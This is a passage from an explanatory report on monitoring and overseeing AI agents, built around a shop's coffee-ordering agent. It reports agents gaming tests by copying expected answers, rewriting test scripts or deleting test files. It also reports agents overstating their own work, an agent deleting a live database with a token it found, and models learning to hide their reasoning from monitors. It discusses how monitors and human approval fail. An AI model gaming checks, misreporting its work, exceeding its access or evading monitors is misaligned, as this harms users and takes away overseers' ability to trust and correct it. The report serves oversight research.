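The measures closest to the target are often the slowest to arrive. Rao and colleagues cite research describing correct answers for deployed systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". For the shop, the slow measures are returns and lost customers.

Incomplete figures can make a failure look like an improvement. Suppose customers have 30 days to return a product, and a third of all returns arrive in the first week. The agent switches to a cheaper supplier, and the final return rate doubles from 6% to 12%. After a week, the dashboard shows that customers have returned 4% of the new orders, which seems better than the usual 6%. The owner should compare orders of the same age. Customers had returned only 2% of older orders after one week, so the problem is already visible on day seven.

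Lost customers take longer to detect, because someone who shops once a month isn't noticeably absent until the second month. Pandey describes a ranking system optimised for clicks, where clicks rose while users slowly stopped coming back. Nobody noticed for several weeks, partly because separate teams monitored clicks and returning users.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) studied four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. Missing and late input data gave early warning of trouble, while monitoring based on patients' outcomes had to wait until those outcomes were recorded. The systems' probabilities also tended to become unreliable before their ranking of patients did, so checking whether events predicted at 20% happen a fifth of the time may give earlier warning than tracking overall accuracy. The study was retrospective and found associations, so missing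 data may be a symptom of a change in the hospital's routines rather than the cause of the systems' decline.

### When the monitor becomes a target

Every measure here is a proxy, and it works as a monitor only while nobody is optimising for it. Suppose the owner tells the agent to minimise both parts of the paired metric, stock cost and unfilled orders. The agent can bring both to zero by removing coffee from the catalogue. The shop then loses the whole $36 a day, and neither measure reveals the problem any more. Participants in the NIST workshops named Goodhart's law as a major obstacle to monitoring, along with the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to get.

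People can also distort a measure. A manager whose bonus depends on a quiet month can raise h, or record a late delivery as a new order. People can distort a measure without any incentive, too. Luis and colleagues had hospital staff accept or reject an AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one site and rose at the other, although nobody had updated the AI. On a dashboard, that rise would look like an improvement in the AI, but the researchers suspect that the staff were becoming more willing to accept whatever it reported.

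It therefore helps to keep at least one measure out of the agent's instructions, its training and anyone's bonus criteria. Random audits are the hardest to game, since neither the agent nor the manager knows which sessions the auditors will read. But if the owner rewrites the agent's instructions after each audit until the auditors find no faults, the agent may avoid only the faults they can spot.

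## Can another AI model watch the agent?

An AI model can read all of an agent's sessions, while people can read only a small sample. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that developers now commonly use a large language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The actions include the commands the agent sends to its tools and what the tools return. The written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces while it works towards an answer.

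The monitor also needs a rubric, a description of what to look for. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting reward hacking, the monitor receives a transcript and a short definition with examples, such as tampering with tests or flattering an evaluator. It reasons about the case, then estimates from 0 to 100 how likely the user would be to want it flagged.

The owner can set a threshold on that number, such as 70, and have every session above it trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. The alert can go to a person, to a second model that checks the session more closely, or to software that holds the action until somebody approves it. Only the last helps with an action that nobody can undo. For the coffee orders, an email to the manager the next morning would be soon enough.

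When the metric is wrong, the monitor's rubric needs to include the target as well as the agent's instruction. A monitor given only the instruction, to minimise stock cost per item sold, will find that the agent has followed it. Unlike a metric, the target can be written as an ordinary sentence, such as "customers should find what they came for", and a language model can work with that. An owner who never thought of empty shelves won't write that sentence. The monitor might flag them anyway, because it was trained on a lot of text about shops, but this can't be relied on.

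Monitors can also find faults in the task. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes Docent, a tool researchers used to discover that some benchmarks contained unsolvable problems. It helps to know about such problems before the agents start, given what agents at OpenAI did when their tasks were impossible.

### Why most alerts are false

When failures are rare, even an accurate monitor raises more false alarms than real ones. The share of its alerts that are real is

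real share = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of sessions with a failure, c is the share of those failures the monitor catches, and f is the share of sound sessions it flags by mistake. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions, and its monitor catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound sessions:

| Sessions with a failure | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
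|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 200 (2%) | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 or 10 | 500 | 2% |

The middle row is close to the rate of severe overselling that Transluce's AI judges found in real programming sessions.

Measured error rates also suggest that most of a monitor's alerts can be false. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) cites METR's findings that GPT-5 hacked 18 of 789 runs and that METR's detector missed 16.7% of hacks, with a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. At those rates, the detector would catch 15 of the 18 hacks and raise about 35 false alarms, so seven in ten alerts would be false. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a later study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but raised three false alarms for every two real catches.

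Reducing false alarms would help the monitor in the middle row much more than catching more failures would. If it wrongly flagged 1% of sound sessions instead of 5%, the share of its flags that are real failures would rise from 28% to 66%. If it caught all 200 failures instead, that share would rise only to 29%.

Another option is to pass every alert to a second monitor. If that monitor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 180 real alerts and 25 false ones remain, so 88% are real. However, the two together miss 20 failures instead of 10. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because a session that looks suspicious for an innocent reason will often look suspicious to both models.

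The calculation is different for an agent that fails in every session, as the shop's ordering agent does. The same monitor would flag about 95 of every 100 sessions if the agent were faulty and about 5 if it were sound, so a few days of alerts would show whether it was faulty. But a monitor that lacks information it needs to recognise the fault will probably miss it every time.

### Three detectors on the same programs

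EvilGenie, a benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, compares three ways to detect cheating on 154 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a template for the solution, a file of tests with the expected answers, and the script that ran the tests. The agent could read and change everything in the folder, so it could easily cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or rewriting the tests.

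The researchers held back 30% of each puzzle's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. Their first detector flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. The second flagged any change to the test files. The third was an AI judge that read the problem and the finished program, but not the tests. It classed the program as a reward hack, a legitimate attempt or a heuristic, meaning a shortcut that works for many inputs but not all.

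Nine of the puzzles had faulty tests. One puzzle asked for a pair of numbers. For a certain input, any positive number could come first, but the test accepted only 20250126. Agents hacked far more often on these ambiguous puzzles. Codex, running GPT-5, copied expected answers into its program on 0.7% of the clear puzzles and 44% of the ambiguous ones.

The researchers then read the flagged programs themselves. Among 308 programs by Codex and Claude Code, they confirmed 12 hacks, and they compared seven models as judges:

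| Judge | False alarms, clear puzzles | Missed hacks, clear puzzles | False alarms, ambiguous puzzles | Missed hacks, ambiguous puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which the table omits, each missed one hack on the clear puzzles and raised no false alarms there.

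The hidden tests added little to this. Of the 14 programs they flagged from the three agents in the comparison, seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest programs that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case. The hidden tests also missed three of Claude's heuristics, which passed every test, and some of its programs with copied answers, which didn't qualify for flagging because they failed even the visible tests.

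The check on test files raised six alerts, all for Gemini. In one case, the agent had rewritten the test script, although its program would have passed the original. In the other five, it had deleted the test files after passing, apparently to tidy up. This kind of check is exact and takes little compute, but it can't detect an agent that copies the answers and leaves the files alone.

The judges probably did well because a list of stored answers is easy to spot in a short program, while a failed hidden test may only mean that the program was slow. The hidden tests were also drawn at random from the same pool as the visible ones, so a heuristic that exploited a gap in the pool could pass both. Zhao and colleagues found much larger gaps between visible and hidden scores when their hidden tests combined features that the visible tests had checked separately. EvilGenie is therefore better evidence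 against its own hidden tests than against held-out measures in general. Gabor and colleagues still recommend hidden tests as a first filter that takes few resources, because on the clear puzzles no program with copied answers passed all the hidden tests.

Twelve hacks are too few to rank the better judges. The researchers also checked only a few of the programs that no detector had flagged, so the count could leave out hacks that all three detectors missed.

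The judges' success may not carry over to other work. Gabor and colleagues note that in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, judges did much worse on repairs to real software than on short puzzles. METR's higher false-alarm rate, 4.6% compared with 1% on EvilGenie, also came from longer and more complicated tasks. If the work has no clear tests, the judge may not have a precise description of success. For example, a judge asked whether an agent has written a good marketing plan has to rely on its own assessment, which may be the same as the agent's.

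Users can supply some of the missing evidence. OpenAI describes a method in which a reasoning model reads conversations and checks users' reactions for signs that the AI system failed to help them, even if the users hadn't noticed. This suits a chat assistant, whose users write back, but the shop's ordering agent receives no messages from customers who found no coffee.

### A monitor that made things worse

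A monitor that intervenes becomes part of the process it watches, and its corrections can do damage. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. CLAI, a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, studied Pythia, a system that detects symptoms in patients' records and repeatedly rewrites its own instructions to improve its results.

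The researchers tried it on three symptoms: shortness of breath (present in 23% of cases), chest pain (12%) and the "brain fog" of long COVID (3%). The system's sensitivity, the share of true cases it found, swung between 100% and zero from one round to the next. The swings were larger for rarer symptoms. For brain fog, one version was 95% accurate but found no cases.

That version did worse than a program that always answers "no". In 1,000 records with 30 cases of brain fog, such a program is right 970 times, or 97% of the time. A program that finds none of the 30 cases and is right only 950 times must also have flagged 20 people who didn't have the symptom. CLAI attributes the collapse to the system being optimised for better scores, which it could raise by becoming more cautious about reporting a symptom. The shop example has the same problem, except that the system there missed customers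 instead of patients.

The researchers then added a guiding agent to watch the process and redirect it. When the system became too cautious, the guiding agent pushed it to report more cases. The system then reported too many, the next correction made it too cautious again, and the swings grew larger.

Small numbers may explain part of this. If a test set of 100 records contains three cases, finding one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity by 33 percentage points. With 23 cases, the change is about four points. A guide that responds to every such jump is often responding to chance.

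The remedy that worked was a selector agent, which did not intervene during the rounds but picked the best version from all of them at the end. With it, the system scored 331% higher than word lists compiled by experts for brain fog and 7% higher for chest pain. The large gap for brain fog may reflect a poor word list as much as a good system.

CLAI concludes, "don't try to steer a chaotic process", but three symptoms and one guiding agent are too little evidence for such a general claim. A guide that made smaller corrections, or waited for several bad rounds before acting, might have done better. Choosing the best version afterwards also has a weakness, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck, so somebody should test the chosen version on new records. It also works only when the bad versions do no harm. The hospital could discard a version that found no brain fog, because no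 patient's care depended on it. The shop can't go back and choose its best month, but it could test ordering rules on last year's sales before using one.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

An agent's actions may look innocent when its reasoning does not, so developers have monitored both. In a 2025 OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues reported reward hacking by an early version of one of the company's reasoning models. They had AI judges read its finished work and its chain of thought. They also warned against punishing a model in training for what it writes in its chain of thought. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) summarise the danger that a model under this pressure may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour.

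Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring an agent's written reasoning to work. The agent must need to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems, people must be able to read that reasoning, and it must match what the model computes. The monitor must also recognise harmful behaviour in the reasoning, and do so better than it could from the agent's actions alone.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) was fairly encouraging, since it found that models struggle to control what their written reasoning contains. By November, the company was more pessimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Models that predict ordinary text better can do more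 without written reasoning, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

This is awkward for developers, because better text prediction is much of what makes a model better at everything else. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link and argues that all the leading laboratories should publish such evidence for their own models.

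AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, found in pre-release tests of models that several of the properties monitors depend on are weakening. According to Taylor and colleagues, some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

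The result means that a fairly long piece of thinking can leave no written record, though it doesn't show that Astra conceals anything. Calculating when to reorder coffee takes a person a minute or two, so a current model may place the order without writing down the delivery time it assumed. The manager would then have to ask for that assumption instead of looking it up in the trace.

Anthropic reports the same trend. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Anthropic's researchers are therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. Lindsey considers it more urgent than before to improve, test and deploy these monitors.

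*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a poorly specified training reward makes a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor. A developer who rewards the wrong thing may therefore get a model that misbehaves and is harder to monitor.

For now, an agent's written reasoning is useful for monitoring. In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, most of the agents that took a shortcut named or questioned it in their own records. But a monitor that searches for signs of deliberate wrongdoing would find none in the shop's ordering agent, whose reasoning treats its actions as part of its job.

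### What laboratories publish about their own monitors

The large developers use these methods on their internal programming and research agents. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the actions and reasoning of its internal coding agents and flag attempts to get around security controls.

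OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers the system had by October. Probes, small detectors that read a model's activations, come first, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. Like the second monitor in the calculation above, each automated layer can discard false alarms before they reach a person.

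A monitor can only catch failures in the sessions it covers. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, had it been running. A monitor that catches 95% of failures in the sessions it covers, but covers only half the sessions, catches fewer than half of all failures if they are spread evenly.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors internal use. It covers automated reviews after the fact, evaluations of those reviews, and measures that block actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how well they oversee their agents' actions, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside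 the company and verify those figures.

That would fill a gap in what AI companies report. Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about monitoring written reasoning, using one indicator for each of their five conditions. No company reported all five indicators, though each indicator was reported by at least one company. Most of the results came from private tests, so outsiders can't easily repeat them or compare companies. Publication may not be enough to stop the decline, either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting that it was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models.

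OpenAI built its system to find misalignment and unauthorised behaviour. An order for coffee based on last month's delivery time is neither.

### When the monitor has the same old facts

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists ordinary mistakes among the things a monitor should detect. But there seems to be no published test of whether an AI monitor notices a stale plan when the monitor and the agent rely on the same outdated information.

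The nearest evidence comes from an ambiguous puzzle in EvilGenie. One of the puzzle's tests contained a wrong answer, and an agent's program reproduced it. Many of the judges took this for an honest error because they hadn't seen the tests. A better judge would have had the same difficulty without seeing them.

The shop's monitor would be in that position after the supplier's move. It reads that delivery takes three days, that the shop sells ten packs a day and that the agent ordered when 40 were left. These figures are consistent, so it approves the order. Adding more monitors doesn't help, because ten that all read the same old delivery time may miss as many stale plans as one would. Ten monitors would all miss the same plan only about one time in a thousand if each missed half of all stale plans independently.

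Once a delivery has arrived late, the trace contains evidence against the plan, but whether the monitor uses it may depend on how the rubric is worded. In Chao and colleagues' tests of outdated memories, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better when asked whether an old fact still held than when given a request worded as if it did. A monitor should therefore probably check whether delivery still takes three days, rather than whether the order is right for a three-day delivery. This is an inference, since the tests concerned facts about users, not the supervision of an agent.

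The monitor can catch the problem before the first late delivery only if it has information that the agent doesn't, such as the supplier's current website. Ordinary software can check the website at lower cost, once somebody has listed the delivery time as an assumption.

An AI monitor may be more useful for drawing up the list of assumptions that the software checks. It could read a month of orders, work out that the number 40 makes sense only if delivery takes about three days, and add that assumption to the list. Researchers could test how many assumptions it would overlook by hiding known ones in a trace.

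## What do human reviewers catch and miss?

A human reviewer can ask whether an agent reached its result in an acceptable way, even if the result passes every check. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, includes a case where this mattered. Passi and Singh followed biologists and computer scientists who test programming agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, on routine laboratory tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly, then averaged those across the group. Instead, it treated one fly with a lot of labelled data as the whole group.

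That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and counted as correct. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. For example, if five flies move at 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 millimetres per second, the agent gets the right average by picking the third, but picking the fifth in the next experiment would make its answer about 33% too high.

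Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. The agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong. A stale plan fits this description, because ordering coffee at 40 packs no longer serves the goal of profit. The wrong metric fits less well, because the fault is in what the owner asked for.

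### Before, during and after the work

According to Passi and Singh, people can oversee a system effectively only if they know what it can do and how it fails, see what it is doing, can control its behaviour, and intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three. The shop's manager has to know that the ordering rule depends on the delivery time, see that the agent still assumes three days, be able to change the rule, and act before the shelf is empty. They found that developers concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

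People can supervise an agent by auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it live or steering it beforehand. The audit of the fly experiment worked, but an audit may come too late if the agent has already acted on its own result.

The laboratory illustrates live monitoring with an agent that labels each video frame according to whether a fly's leg is on the ground or swinging. The lead researcher first checks a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when the fly walks. If they don't, something is wrong. But this check can miss an indexing error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The program still runs without errors, and the plot still shows the legs alternating. To notice the shift, a reviewer would probably have to know about the two ways of counting and compare the labels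 with individual frames.

Ryo's team examined its agents' results after the runs instead of watching them live, so the example is better evidence of what to look for than of whether anybody would spot it in time.

Steering means setting the agent's limits and instructions before it starts. The team disagreed about how much to specify. A sparse prompt gave the agent only the goal, the data and the desired output. A detailed prompt added intermediate steps and helper functions, which the project's supervisor worried could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed one cost more to run. Giving away the method doesn't matter to a business that only wants the work done. But someone still has to write the detailed instructions, which can't cover exceptions the writer hasn't thought of.

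### Long records and mistaken summaries

To check an agent's method, a reviewer has to read its trace, which can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a case in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute takes half an hour, and looking up the answer may be quicker.

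*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser and shows its steps, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, participants asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, in six attempts, was estimating the youth price when the agent couldn't find it. Only three participants noticed.

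Another participant used the agent to order food. The participant believed the log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. Transluce found severe overselling in about 2% of real programming sessions, which suggests that such false reports also occur in ordinary work. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards isn't reliable, because the explanation can be wrong too.

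The second study compared ways of summarising the trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of its steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

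In the third study, the researchers linked the list to the full trace. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73% for the ordinary display. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. This may be because the display put a green tick beside any requirement listed as met in the agent's record, even if the record was wrong. With so few participants, the true effect on confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

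A list of assumptions still seems the most useful of these displays for the shop. It would show the manager "delivery takes three days", but the manager would have to know or find out that this is no longer true.

### When the work looks finished

Studies have found that reliable automation makes people complacent, so they monitor it less. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation" that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the system but deprives them of the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later research, including a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris, found that people who hand over more of a task may understand the system's state less well and intervene less effectively.

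Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how this applies to AI agents. Each of 36 participants used an agent to write six short Python programs. Two of the agent's programs were correct, two visibly failed the automatic checks, and two contained a defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told the participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

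In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Across all the silent defects, participants got this far:

| What the participant did | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Received a program with a silent defect | 71 |
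| Checked anything beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. Nearly everyone did some checking, but many checks could not have exposed the fault. In 79% of cases where participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager will learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

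Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, but programming skill did. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. Participants' success rate also rose from 28% to 51% after they saw the results of their first three tasks, which may be due to the feedback, practice or both.

Participants seemed more careful after a visible failure, but a single correct program may have been enough to undo that caution. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

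Experienced professionals also rely on tests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use agents. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, partly because reviewing an agent's code is difficult. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so habits may differ elsewhere.

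Reviewers of real code also become more lenient towards agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that agents had proposed to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 28% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42% in the last tenth, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell during the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

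Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely. That argument isn't conclusive, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and the study didn't measure the code's quality.

### Approving by reflex

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic's engineers, describes approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

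In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which it calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

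Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop during a session, because the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some prompts also give people too little information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. A typical prompt shows a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

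The shop could have the same problem if its manager had to approve every coffee order. After the supplier moved, the manager would see the same prompt to approve 60 packs as on the fifty occasions when that was the right amount. Reading it more closely wouldn't help unless it also included the delivery time the agent assumed and when the agent last confirmed it.

Supervising agents can also be tiring. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers about mental fatigue from using or supervising AI too much. *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI had experienced this fatigue, and that people who supervised several agents were among those most at risk. Work requiring a lot of AI oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information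 overload (Fortune, 2026).

*AI Brain Fry*, an article in The Work Forward that draws on an interview with one of the researchers, links this fatigue to 39% more major errors. The survey can't show that supervision causes the fatigue or the errors, because demanding jobs may involve more supervision, more fatigue and more errors.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand than new users but interrupt the agent more often, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are watching actively.

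Users may be deciding sensibly where to spend their attention. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which give them something to judge, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Fewer interventions also don't necessarily mean worse results. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

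The number of interruptions doesn't show how many failures people catch. If 20 of 1,000 turns contain a silent failure and a user interrupts 90 turns, the user could catch all 20 failures. Interrupting at random would catch about two on average. Some of the increase in interruptions may also occur because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it.

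Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone. Studies that measured reviewing more directly give little support to the idea that experience with agents is enough to make someone a good reviewer. Experience made no difference to how many silent defects Dissanayake's participants found, and the reviewers in Yu's study commented less as they gained it.

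Humans are also less involved in more complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. This is partly because nobody can practically approve each of several hundred steps.

The agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. That helps only if the agent detects that it lacks information. The shop's ordering agent treats three-day delivery as certain, so it would not ask about it.

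Manual approval is becoming less common by design. By summer 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off the prompts or told the agent to stop asking before running shell commands. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. Auto mode's classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems, so it isn't designed to block an ordinary coffee order.

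### What people know that the data don't

People can supply information that no measurement contains, but this helps only if something draws their attention to the relevant assumption. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. The family knows where it lives, but the trace may not mention it. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

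At the shop, a delivery driver might mention the new warehouse to the clerk weeks before the supplier updates its website. Neither the agent nor a monitor that reads only its trace would have access to this information. To help, the clerk has to know that the delivery time matters and whom to tell, but doesn't need to understand language models. This fits the finding that skill in the work itself helped reviewers more than familiarity with agents did.

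People can also decide that the goal no longer makes sense. Several participants in the Magentic-UI studies changed what they wanted once they saw partial results, for example by adding dishes after reading the menu. In Claude Code, 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. If the shop's owner plans to stop selling coffee next month, even a perfect ordering rule will leave the shop with unwanted packs. Only the owner knows about that plan, and it doesn't show up in sales figures or delivery times.

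### Who takes the blame

A company can also put a person in charge of an agent without giving them any real chance to correct it. Passi and Singh warn that users then become "moral crumple zones", a term from a 2019 paper by Madeleine Clare Elish. They take the blame for failures that others shaped, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose the shop's night clerk has to approve coffee orders but can see only the number of packs. The clerk could be blamed when the shelf is empty because they approved every order.

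Passi and Singh want developers to make agents easier to inspect, for instance by letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want companies that use agents to give reviewers enough time, training and authority. Their fieldwork comes from one laboratory and doesn't test whether these changes would help reviewers catch more failures.

The experiments do support their objection to treating an approval as proof that someone checked. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and most of the people who missed a silent defect were confident that their program was correct. It would be fairer to hold the clerk responsible for the empty shelf if the clerk could see the assumed delivery time, call the supplier and pause the order. But the clerk had only a number of packs and an approve button, and no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

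## How do organisations arrange continuing review, and does it work?

The clerk's approval is only meaningful if the shop decides in advance who checks which facts, how often, and who may stop the agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecommunications and media, collects such routines in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). More than 60 companies commented on the first version, and some described how they manage their own agents. Those companies explain their routines well but report few results.

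### Naming an owner

An agent whose work crosses departments may have no obvious owner. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes an agent that handles parental leave by explaining the policy, working out what the employee can claim, suggesting a plan and filing the request. If it applies the policy wrongly, human resources, IT, compliance or whoever runs the leave process could be responsible.

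PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's cases, names a "use case owner" for the agents that draft sections of its internal reports. The owner is accountable for the system's suitability for the job and for proper human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, the developers watch for changes in the underlying model, and staff review the drafts they use. PwC also updates the templates behind the drafts when regulations or markets change.

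The shop needs someone responsible for each metric and each assumption, as well as for the agent. The manager could be responsible for daily profit, and the clerk who talks to the delivery drivers could be responsible for the assumed delivery time. Whoever is responsible for a metric must be able to change it. Otherwise, a person who notices that stock cost no longer tracks profit can report the problem but not fix it.

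*AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* (최, 2026) reports on an IBM-commissioned survey of 3,221 executives in Europe and the Middle East, 98% of whom said their company had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But the executives disagreed on who should answer for harm caused by an agent. The most common choice, the chief information or technology officer, got 17%.

### Limits in words and limits in software

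In April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that serves car rental businesses. According to Aquino, the agent was working in a test environment when its login details failed to match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The token allowed it to delete anything, and the volume had the same name in the test and live systems. The database and its backups were gone in nine seconds, and the founder was still restoring service 30 hours later. He had given the agent explicit safety rules, but no software required anyone to confirm the deletion.

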